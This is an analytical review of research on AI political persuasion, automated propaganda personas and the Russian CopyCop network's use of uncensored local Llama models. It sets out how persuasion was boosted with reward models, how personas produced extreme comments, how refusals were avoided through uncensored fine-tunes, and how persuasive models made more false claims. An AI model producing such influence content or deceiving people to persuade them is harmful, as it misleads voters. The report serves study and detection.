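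### The tuned Llama 8B against GPT-4o

The researchers tried two ways of making the Llama models more persuasive. They fine-tuned them on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first round. They also built a reward model from 56,283 conversations, which predicted how far a given reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, Llama wrote at least twelve replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The supplement to the study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives these results:

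| Model | Persuasion method | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | none | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | both | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | none | 8.5–8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | none | 11.8 |

The small Llama with the reward model was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, given margins of error of roughly a point on each side. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. The data support a narrower claim, since fine-tuning by itself did little and the newer GPT-4o stayed well ahead of the tuned Llama.

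The reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so anyone who copied the set-up would still depend on OpenAI's servers. An open-weight model could presumably do the same job, but the study did not test one. The graphics card would not be much of an obstacle, since it can generate twelve replies at once in little more time than one. The data would be harder to obtain, because the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants who reported their opinions before and after.

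Fine-tuning alone did better in a smaller experiment that used the same 8-billion-parameter model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten questions, such as whether to ban fossil fuels or abolish the penny. A Llama model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions more than one trained only on conspiracy websites, by 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small difference. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments, using a method related to DPO, did not make the model more persuasive.

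That experiment can't show whether the persuasive training made Llama better than an ordinary copy or only repaired the damage done by the conspiracy texts. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. But with about 167 people in each group, the results are too imprecise to overturn those studies.

### More claims and more errors

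The models in the British study argued using one of eight prompts, which included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. The most successful prompt, to present facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and long listening did worse than the plain instruction.

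Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions could explain. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 percent of them accurate overall. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

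The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62 percent of them accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, 78 percent of them accurate. Participants therefore received at least roughly twice as many true claims per conversation, but also at least nine false ones instead of about two. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points and left persuasion almost unchanged.

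Inaccuracy does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. A model told to produce many facts probably soon runs out of those it can state reliably and starts producing less reliable claims, which people still count in its favor.

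A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

Accuracy is a concern with small models because they store fewer facts. More than 30 percent of the claims by the untuned Llama 3.1 8B were inaccurate, though GPT-4.5 did about as badly in one round of the study. If the audience cannot spot the errors, they barely hinder a dishonest user of a local model. An honest campaign would have to give the model checked documents and restrict it to them.

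### Guessing a person's politics and using the guess

A model needs information about a person's politics to adapt a message to them. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B could tell Republicans from Democrats from their online writing. They used text from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Much of the text was not about politics.

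A single text was weak evidence of a user's party. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, and Llama had 0.62 and 0.53, where random guessing would get 0.50. Combining several texts by the same person worked much better. The models rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and the best method counted only the most confident guesses. For example, if a model labels three of a user's texts Republican with confidence 1, 2 and 3, and two Democratic with confidence 4, a simple majority would label the user a Republican. This method counts only the two Democratic guesses and labels the user a Democrat.

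With this method, GPT-4o's score on nonpolitical Reddit comments rose from 0.61 to 0.80, and Llama's guesses also improved. Comments about religion, economics and science revealed the most about users' politics, and those about sports, music and fashion revealed less. The Reddit users were committed enough to be popular among fellow partisans, so ordinary voters would be harder to classify. But the small model needed no special training, and someone running it at home could sort thousands of public profiles without any company noticing.

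Giving the models personal information did little to make their arguments more persuasive, however. In the British study, models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age, education and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 percent higher odds of persuading somebody than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't isolate the effect of personalization.

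Information about voters may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than for tailoring the argument. In the British study, people who disagreed with a position at the start moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. This is partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, the difference is more than ten times what a campaign would gain from tailoring.

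### Newer models against human experts

The 2026 follow-up compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its first three experiments used closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had chatted about a non-political topic. Ordinary people working for a small bonus moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, even after choosing the issues and doing eight hours of paid research. The AI models averaged about 13.9 points.

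The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their result rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed did it persuade no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

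The experiments included no small open-weight model, but one running on a home computer would have most of this advantage in speed. At 60 tokens a second, a model on an RTX 5090 writes 294 words in under seven seconds. The tuned Llama's 9 points in the earlier study are also close to the debaters' result, though the comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed. The small models of late 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and may well be more persuasive, but the results for the two versions of GPT-4o show that general ability alone does not determine how persuasive a model is.

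Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a conversation's effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at prompting political action. In their own fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

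### From a paid survey to an election

Participants in all these experiments were paid to read or talk, whereas a voter can scroll past a political message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore separated receiving a message from the later step of deciding whether to accept it. They tested the second step in two experiments with 10,417 people.

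In the first experiment, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video by 0.35. Claude was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI. The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

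Chen and colleagues used simulations to estimate what a campaign would pay to reach voters. Including that cost, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But nobody had a reliable way to get millions of voters to talk politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign can easily buy more advertising. The researchers concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods.

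Using a free local model barely changes this calculation. In the first experiment, both methods raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, or one new supporter for every eight people. The chatbot typically wrote 258 words per conversation, so eight conversations need about 2,000 words. Generating these on an RTX 5090 uses about a seventh of a cent of electricity, and even with GPT-6 Astra they would cost about 14 cents. Almost all of the $48 to $74 must therefore go toward getting people into the conversation.

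The effectiveness part of the estimate is already out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments in which seven newer models outperformed campaign advertisements. The models were considerably more persuasive when they argued for a policy (the Democratic position) than when they argued against it. More persuasive models lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they don't make voters easier to reach.

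Several studies contacted participants again to see how much of the effect had lasted. Chen and colleagues' results are on a five-point scale, and the other rows are in percentage points.

| What people saw | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36 |
| Message by GPT-4o | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50 |
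| Conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 0.36 | 0.21 | 57 |
| Conversation with newer closed models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14 |

The remaining effects are hard to dismiss as politeness toward the researchers, since people would have little reason to keep up a false answer for months. They are small, though, and an election depends on how many people a campaign reaches as well as how far each one moves:

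change in average opinion = share of voters reached × effect that remains

If a chatbot reached 5 percent of voters a month before the vote and 3.2 points of its effect remained, average opinion would move by 0.16 points. If it reached the same people on the last day, with the full effect of 8.8 points, average opinion would move by 0.44 points. Either shift could matter in a very close race, but few campaigns could get 5 percent of voters to spend nine minutes with a chatbot.

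A written message is much easier to spread than a conversation, and the table suggests that it is nearly as persuasive in the long run. Right after the experiment, talking with GPT-4o had 2.7 points more effect than reading its message. A month later the difference was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Small models also come closest to large ones in short written arguments, so someone with a home computer and a way to reach many readers loses little persuasive effect by using a small model.

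## An experiment in automated propaganda on ordinary hardware

An influence operation on social media needs thousands of posts that seem to come from different people, who each keep the same opinions and manner across discussions. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, tested whether small local models can write such posts without a human editor. For *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), he had four models write 11,520 political comments and used a local model to grade them. He concluded that even individuals can now automate this work, and that governments should focus on detecting campaigns because restricting models will not stop them. His experiment partly supports the claim about automation, but most of the evidence for focusing on detection comes from other sources.

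### Eight invented commenters

In *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), an article for his university, Olejnik describes running four models on a powerful laptop. Three were open-weight models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B), and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome. Each of the three open-weight models would fit on a 24 GB gaming card if quantized to 4 bits.

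He wrote eight personas, short descriptions of fictional commenters. Each had a political position between far left and far right, a style such as aggressive or empathetic, a tone such as sarcastic or analytical, and an instruction such as to agree or disagree. The threads came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the comment that changed their mind. The model replied to the original post in half the trials and to the winning comment in the other half, where it had to address a counter-argument. The eight personas, 180 threads, two kinds of reply and four models gave a total of 11,520 comments.

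A copy of Qwen3 then graded every comment. For persona fidelity, it scored the style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and Olejnik averaged the three. He calculated a separate score for ideology:

ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence is how well the comment's content fits the persona's politics, and intensity is how forcefully the comment expresses them. Both are scored from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the comment contains cues typical of those politics, such as anti-capitalist language for the far left, and 0 otherwise.

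Suppose a far-left persona is meant to be aggressive and condescending, and the judge gives one of its comments 5 for style, 3 for tone and 5 for stance. Its fidelity is (5 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4.33. If the comment also gets 4 for adherence and 5 for intensity and contains a marker, its ideology score is 2.4 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 4.0, out of a maximum of 4.6. The comment also counts as extreme because it has both high intensity and a marker. Olejnik applied that label only to the two far-left and two far-right personas.

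| Model | Fidelity, reply to post | Fidelity, reply to counter-argument | Extreme, reply to post (%) | Extreme, reply to counter-argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.39 | 4.34 | 63.5 | 85.4 |
| Gemini Nano | 4.20 | 4.21 | 49.4 | 76.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.13 | 4.14 | 43.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.07 | 4.05 | 42.4 | 69.2 |

Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3, and the judge found no refusals. The models were much worse at keeping to the requested length. Olejnik asked for comments of about 300 characters, but only 3 to 25 percent of the replies to posts, depending on the model, came within a fifth of that length. For replies to counter-arguments, the range was 20 to 59 percent.

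The share of extreme comments rose by 22 to 29 percentage points when the models had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik had told these personas to be far left or far right, so a mild comment was a failure to play the part, and the increase doesn't mean that arguing radicalized the models. An opponent's argument probably gave them something specific to attack. The replies also differed in length between the two conditions, which may have affected how forceful they seemed to the judge.

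Olejnik found that the choice of model mattered little, accounting for at most about 5 percent of the variation in fidelity and ideology scores. But his test compared only eight persona averages per model, and the large differences between personas could easily hide a moderate difference between models. The model clearly mattered for some personas. When the empathetic far-right persona answered counter-arguments, 67 percent of Gemma's comments were extreme, compared with 37 percent of Qwen's. For the sarcastic far-right persona, at least 94 percent of every model's comments were extreme.

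### A judge without a human check

Qwen3 graded its own comments as well as those of the other models. Its own comments got the lowest fidelity scores, so the grading doesn't seem to have been biased in its favor. A bigger problem is that no human rated any of the comments. Olejnik repeated the grading with Qwen3's randomness switched off, and the scores changed by at most 0.06 points. The grading was therefore consistent, but it could still have repeated the same errors.

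The judge also had an easier task than a reader would, because it was given the persona each comment was supposed to express and only had to rate how well the comment fitted. Olejnik did not have it score comments against the wrong persona, which would have shown how highly it rates any forceful political comment. In a further test, it graded the same comments with and without the surrounding thread. In replies to counter-arguments, including the thread raised the fidelity score of the empathetic moderate persona by 0.47 points and lowered that of the sarcastic right-wing persona by 0.46. These shifts were larger than any difference between the models' averages. Olejnik attributes such drops to badly designed personas, but the only thing that had changed was whether the judge could see the thread.

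The ideology formula also undermines his conclusion that extreme personas are more consistent than moderate ones and therefore easier to automate. A moderate comment that fits its persona perfectly, with 5 for adherence, 2 for intensity and a marker, scores 3.7, while the far-left comment in the earlier example scored 4.0 despite fitting its persona less well. The formula gives forceful comments higher scores even when the persona should be mild. Even so, the extreme personas didn't consistently do better. The ordinary left-wing persona averaged 4.11, above the far left's 3.96 and the far right's 3.74, and the two personas whose scores varied most were both extreme.

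Automating an operation also takes more than writing and grading comments. The models in this experiment wrote single comments that nobody posted. They did not have to remember earlier conversations, choose whom to answer or keep an account from being banned. Olejnik considers the remaining work a matter of integration. His experiment did not measure how many people such comments would reach or persuade. In *Disinformation* (2025), a talk for the British security research center CREST, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro said that people often overstate the impact of influence operations and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda.

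A year later, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added most of the missing parts in a simulation. It used Gemma 4 31B to play 10,000 ordinary users of an invented social network, 1,000 propagandists, and a manager who revised the propagandists' instructions. Trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points more on a 0-to-10 scale than in runs without the propagandists.

Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, presents the simulation as proof that AI can run a whole campaign, and it does show that the software can run one from planning to evaluation. The size of the effect means little, because the researchers' own formula determined how far each post moved a simulated user. The formula multiplied seven numbers, including the user's trust in the source and a model's rating of how persuasive the post was. The simulation also had one propagandist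 for every ten users, far more than a real network would have. The paper cautions that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation ran on data-center chips, so it provides no evidence about home hardware.

### What human readers noticed

People had rated similar material before Olejnik's experiment. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Chan and colleagues prompted 13 models to write false news stories, social media profiles, posts and replies about British politics. They ran five of the models at 4 bits with Ollama, as a home user might. In three experiments, 2,340 people in Britain each saw texts by one model mixed with an equal number by human writers, and labeled each text as human or AI.

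Participants judged 62 percent of the texts by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to be human-written, and 59 percent of those by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Texts by nine of the 13 models passed for human more than half the time. Olejnik writes that people in the study could tell AI from human text only 42 percent of the time, but the detection rate depended on the model. It was 38 percent for Llama 3 and averaged roughly 50 percent across the 13 models.

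In the two experiments about a member of Parliament accused of misusing campaign funds, participants judged texts by Llama 3 and Gemini to be human-written more often than texts by the human writers. This did not happen in the third experiment, about a changed date for local elections in London, where the texts needed local detail. The human writers were other researchers, so the result doesn't show that a model can outdo a professional propagandist or a real Londoner. Unlike somebody scrolling through a feed, however, participants knew that they were looking for AI and saw fifteen texts of each type from the same model, which made repeated phrases easier to spot.

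Llama 3 70B is too large for a consumer GPU, but text from Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which has fewer than 3 billion parameters, passed for human writing about as often as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues estimated that a commercial writing service would charge about $4,500 a month for ten short articles a day, while generating them with Gemini would cost 30 cents. Based on the earlier estimate for an RTX 5090, the electricity to generate them at home would cost about 14 cents.

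There were no refusals in Olejnik's experiment, but in the British study Llama 2, Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro each refused more than 10 percent of at least one set of requests. The other ten models rarely or never refused. Williams and colleagues had asked for false claims about voting rules and real politicians, whereas Olejnik asked for opinions in a debate, which models have little reason to refuse. Refusing election requests has a drawback, since Llama 2 and Gemma also turned down some harmless questions about elections. Williams and colleagues point out that many of the texts an operation needs look innocent on their own.

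### Which opinions open models will express

In *How Far Will They Go?*, Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) tested the range of opinions that open-weight models will write. The researchers, at the University of Southern California, wrote 90 statements on ten subjects, including abortion, gun policy and taxation, covering nine positions on each subject from the extreme left to the extreme right. They asked 31 models to express each statement in a social media post of up to 280 characters, and repeated every request ten times. A judge scored each post from 0 to 9 for how well it conveyed the opinion, with 0 for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and the researchers divided the score by 9.

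With a plain request, the models averaged 0.853, or 7.7 out of 9. Of the 31 models, 29 scored higher on left-leaning positions than on right-leaning ones, with the widest gaps on subjects such as immigration and LGBTQ rights. The lean in the table is the average position a model expressed, weighted by its scores, where 0 is the extreme left, 4 is neutral and 8 is the extreme right.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Mean score | Lean |
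|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.968 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.938 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 0.918 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 0.879 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 0.621 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 0.252 | 4.03 |

The lean was slight in most models and strongest in the larger Qwen3.5 models, which failed or refused more often. Such models would hinder a right-wing propagandist more than a left-wing one. Williams and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the three models that refused most often, which refused more when asked to write as a right-wing person.

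One possible cause is that safety training discourages attacks on minorities, which appear more often in extreme right-wing statements on these subjects. Another is that the right-wing statements were harsher than the left-wing ones. Ruiz and colleagues did not have outsiders check whether the two ends of each scale were equally extreme.

A high score shows that a model will express an opinion it has been given, but it doesn't measure the quality of the post. Falcon-H1 1.5B, the highest scorer, is small enough to run on almost any computer, but it may have done little more than reword the statement. A low score is also ambiguous, since Gemma 3 1B may have refused the task or failed to understand it.

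The judge was another version of the Qwen3 model that Olejnik had used, but this time people checked its work. On 210 posts, it agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.795, better than any other judge or panel the researchers tried. The human annotators agreed much less with one another, scoring 0.478 on a related measure. These results make Olejnik's scores for political stance somewhat more believable, but they don't show how well the judge recognizes sarcasm or condescension.

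### Detecting campaigns instead of restricting models

Olejnik argues that restrictions come too late because capable weights are already public and operators can easily replace one model with another. The California results support him on this point. Qwen3.5 27B is far less compliant than Gemma 3 27B, but an operator can download Gemma instead, which is the same size. His argument is weaker for unreleased models. If a future model were much more persuasive, withholding its weights would deny operators that improvement, even though they would keep the older models. Olejnik did not measure persuasion, so his experiment can't show how likely this is. Governments can also restrict some models and still work on detection.

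Running a model locally hides only the writing of the posts, so the propaganda can still be detected. The social network can see when an account posts, whom it answers and which internet address it uses. But investigators lose the developer's record of requests. OpenAI has used such records to find and shut down influence operations on its own service.

Olejnik's most original suggestion is that automated accounts may be detectable because they are too consistent. He reasons that a person's tone and opinions vary with mood and subject, while a persona's stay the same across many debates. But he never scored real commenters, so his experiment cannot show whether the personas were more consistent than a committed activist or a party's press office. The personas were also consistent partly because he gave the model identical instructions for every comment. The idea would fail if real partisans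 were just as consistent, or if operators could add enough variety to imitate ordinary users without weakening their message.

The best available test gives the idea mixed support. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents each Twitter account's activity as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. It divides each string into segments and measures how much the account's behavior changes from one to the next. People's behavior changed moderately. Some automated accounts hardly changed, as Olejnik would expect, but others changed much more than people do, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose.

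One of their datasets contained 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. These accounts varied the makeup of their posts, such as the mix of text, links and hashtags, more than people did. A search for accounts with unusually uniform posts would have missed many of them. This measure doesn't cover opinions or tone, so the accounts could still have been consistent in Olejnik's sense.

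Comparing accounts with one another worked better. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change their behavior in similar ways, and a program trained on this pattern reached an average F1 score of 0.88 across 32 influence operations, compared with 0.76 for a method based on synchronized posting. For the ChatGPT accounts, synchronized posting scored higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.94 for behavior change. The program learned each campaign from accounts that Twitter had already exposed. It can find more members of a known network, but the study doesn't show that it could discover a new one.

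Detection would also be less reliable on a real network than such scores suggest, because most accounts there belong to people. The method of Ariyarathne and colleagues scored 0.86 at telling individual automated accounts from human ones. Suppose it sorts 86 percent of each group correctly and 500 of 10,000 accounts are automated. It would flag 430 of the automated accounts, but also 1,330 of the 9,500 human ones, so about three out of four flagged accounts would be human. A platform could use the results to decide which accounts to examine, but not to ban accounts automatically.

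Test data can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing automated accounts with people who post just as often, because random users are too easy to tell apart from them. It also warns that detectors often fail when the personas change. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector built for accounts run by language models, relies partly on rapid and repetitive activity. The scheduling software produces those patterns, so an operator can change them without changing the model.

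In addition to consistency, Olejnik would use an operation's servers and posting software, which he expects to give better evidence of who is behind it because an operator can replace a model in an afternoon but not the rest of the system. He wants platforms to keep records of reply chains, posting times and internet addresses, and to let independent auditors examine them within the limits of privacy law. Outside researchers seldom have such access, as Olejnik and colleagues note in their simulation paper, and important signals may become clear only after a campaign has ended.

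## CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs its own models

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites, run from Russia, that rewrites other outlets' articles with open-weight models on its own server. Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence to businesses and governments, named the network. Microsoft calls it Storm-1516, but some researchers use that name for the whole operation and CopyCop only for the websites. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the network's operators set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. The sites pose as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers, and their main purpose is to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

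### From copied articles to a private server

One of the operation's early sites, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the original source's name with DCWeekly's. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the site's archive to show that the copying stopped on September 20. One article published that day included a notice that GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI, had generated it. The new articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories from Fox News or Russian state media, but different wording.

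The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, and similar sites soon appeared. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve of them, including The Boston Times and London Crier. By March 2024 they had published more than 19,000 articles, and each site seemed to post automatically every hour. More than 90 articles on one site contained the operators' instruction to rewrite a French news story "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Other traces again pointed to OpenAI's models.

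That report came out on May 9, 2024, three weeks after Meta released Llama 3. Between May 10 and May 12 the operators registered 120 more websites, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They moved the network to American hosting companies, published under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists and left fewer signs of AI in the articles.

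By the end of 2024, the operators also had their own server. On December 31, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and disclosed that the center had built a server for generative AI tools and the articles they produced. The center wanted to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which cited the Treasury. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, helped pay for the server, its maintenance and the rent of the apartment that housed it. The operators therefore seem to have moved at least part of their writing from OpenAI's models to their own server during 2024.

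### Who runs the network

Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan operates the websites with support from the center and the GRU. Dougan is a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. In March 2024 he said he owned the sites that followed DCWeekly but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

Two governments have published findings that contradict him. The US Treasury concluded that the GRU directed and financed the center's work, including its operations against the 2024 presidential election. VIGINUM (2025), the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, analyzed 77 of the network's operations up to March 2025. In its English summary, VIGINUM connects the network with Dougan and with the circles of the Russian nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin and the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian owner of a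 company that paid internet trolls. It also names Yury Khoroshenky, a suspected officer of GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political interference.

These findings partly depend on one another. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), VIGINUM treated the American sanctions as an indication that the center might be producing the network's content. Microsoft describes the operation as a likely offshoot of Prigozhin's troll company. The investigators agree that the Russian state is behind the network, but they are less certain how its parts are connected.

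Stronger evidence appeared in November 2026, when hackers published files from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), an article for the German newsroom Correctiv, reports that the files confirm the center financed Dougan. In 2022 and 2023, Khoroshenky regularly sent him proof of payment for the fake websites. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports from the messages that Khoroshenky worked under cover as a deputy director of the center and was telling Dougan what to post as early as May 2022.

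The hackers are anonymous, and their files are incomplete. According to Bernhard's *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026), Correctiv checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the files. The payments Hock describes predate the AI server. The claim that the GRU paid for the server still rests on the Treasury's account and on Ukrainian intelligence. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Unit 29155 paid for both the servers and the AI tools.

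Dougan seems to have earned little. Lyndell found him complaining in 2026 about his meager income and Russian internet censorship, and threatening to move to Belarus. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025, the same month Russia gave him a medal, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

### The evidence for Llama

The first evidence that the network runs local models comes from Dougan's statements, which Recorded Future collected in its September 2025 report. At a meeting in Moscow that January, he complained that there were no good models for promoting Russian news. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In June he told French media he did not rely on commercial APIs. The footage showed a script with a command to restart Ollama,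 a program for running local models.

Recorded Future also found that in March 2025 a web address linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with local models. It found that a month earlier, one of the fake American news sites had published an article containing the model's apology for being unable to visit websites and a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

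All this is good evidence that Dougan was running open-weight models himself, but much weaker evidence for any particular model. Recorded Future proposed two candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored versions in the Hugging Face and Ollama libraries. Both are versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other developers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Popularity is a sensible basis for a guess, but Dougan could have picked a less popular version or tuned his own.

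The report expresses this uncertainty inconsistently. Its summary calls both models "likely", while the detailed discussion says only that the network is "potentially" using one of them. The report also describes them as versions of Llama 3.1 with knowledge up to March 2023. Meta's documentation gives that date for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whereas Llama 3.1 has training data up to December 2023. Llama 3 is therefore a better match for the January 2023 date in the published article, but the match is approximate, and models often misstate when their knowledge ends.

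Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threat, and its report recommends the company's own products for monitoring the network. But the company published its list of websites, which let other researchers examine the articles. Some of its conclusions do little to help sales, such as its judgment that the network's methods had improved only marginally.

### An outside test of the Llama claim

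Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested the claim on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. They compared these with 2,385 articles by French journalists from the same period. Their test relies on the observation that a model asked to rewrite a text usually changes it less if a model wrote the original. They had seven models rewrite articles from both groups and measured how similar each rewrite was to its original:

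similarity = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If turning a 2,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length or shorter takes 1,200 character insertions, deletions and substitutions, the similarity is 1 − 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4. If a Llama model wrote the CopyCop articles, they should have higher similarity scores than the journalists' articles when Llama rewrites both.

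| Rewriting model | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CopyCop's |
| Dolphin (uncensored Llama 3) | CopyCop's |
| Lexi (uncensored Llama 3) | CopyCop's |
| Mistral 7B | CopyCop's (largest difference) |
| Zephyr 7B | CopyCop's |
| Qwen2 7B | no significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | the journalists' |

The three Llama models behaved as they should if Recorded Future's claim is correct, but so did Mistral's assistant and the Mistral-based Zephyr, though nobody had suspected the network of using either. Icard and colleagues conclude that the network used Llama 3 models and possibly Mistral models. Even this may be too specific, because all seven models had open weights, so the test could not rule out a closed model such as GPT-4. The two groups of articles also differed in style and political purpose, which may have affected how much the models changed them.

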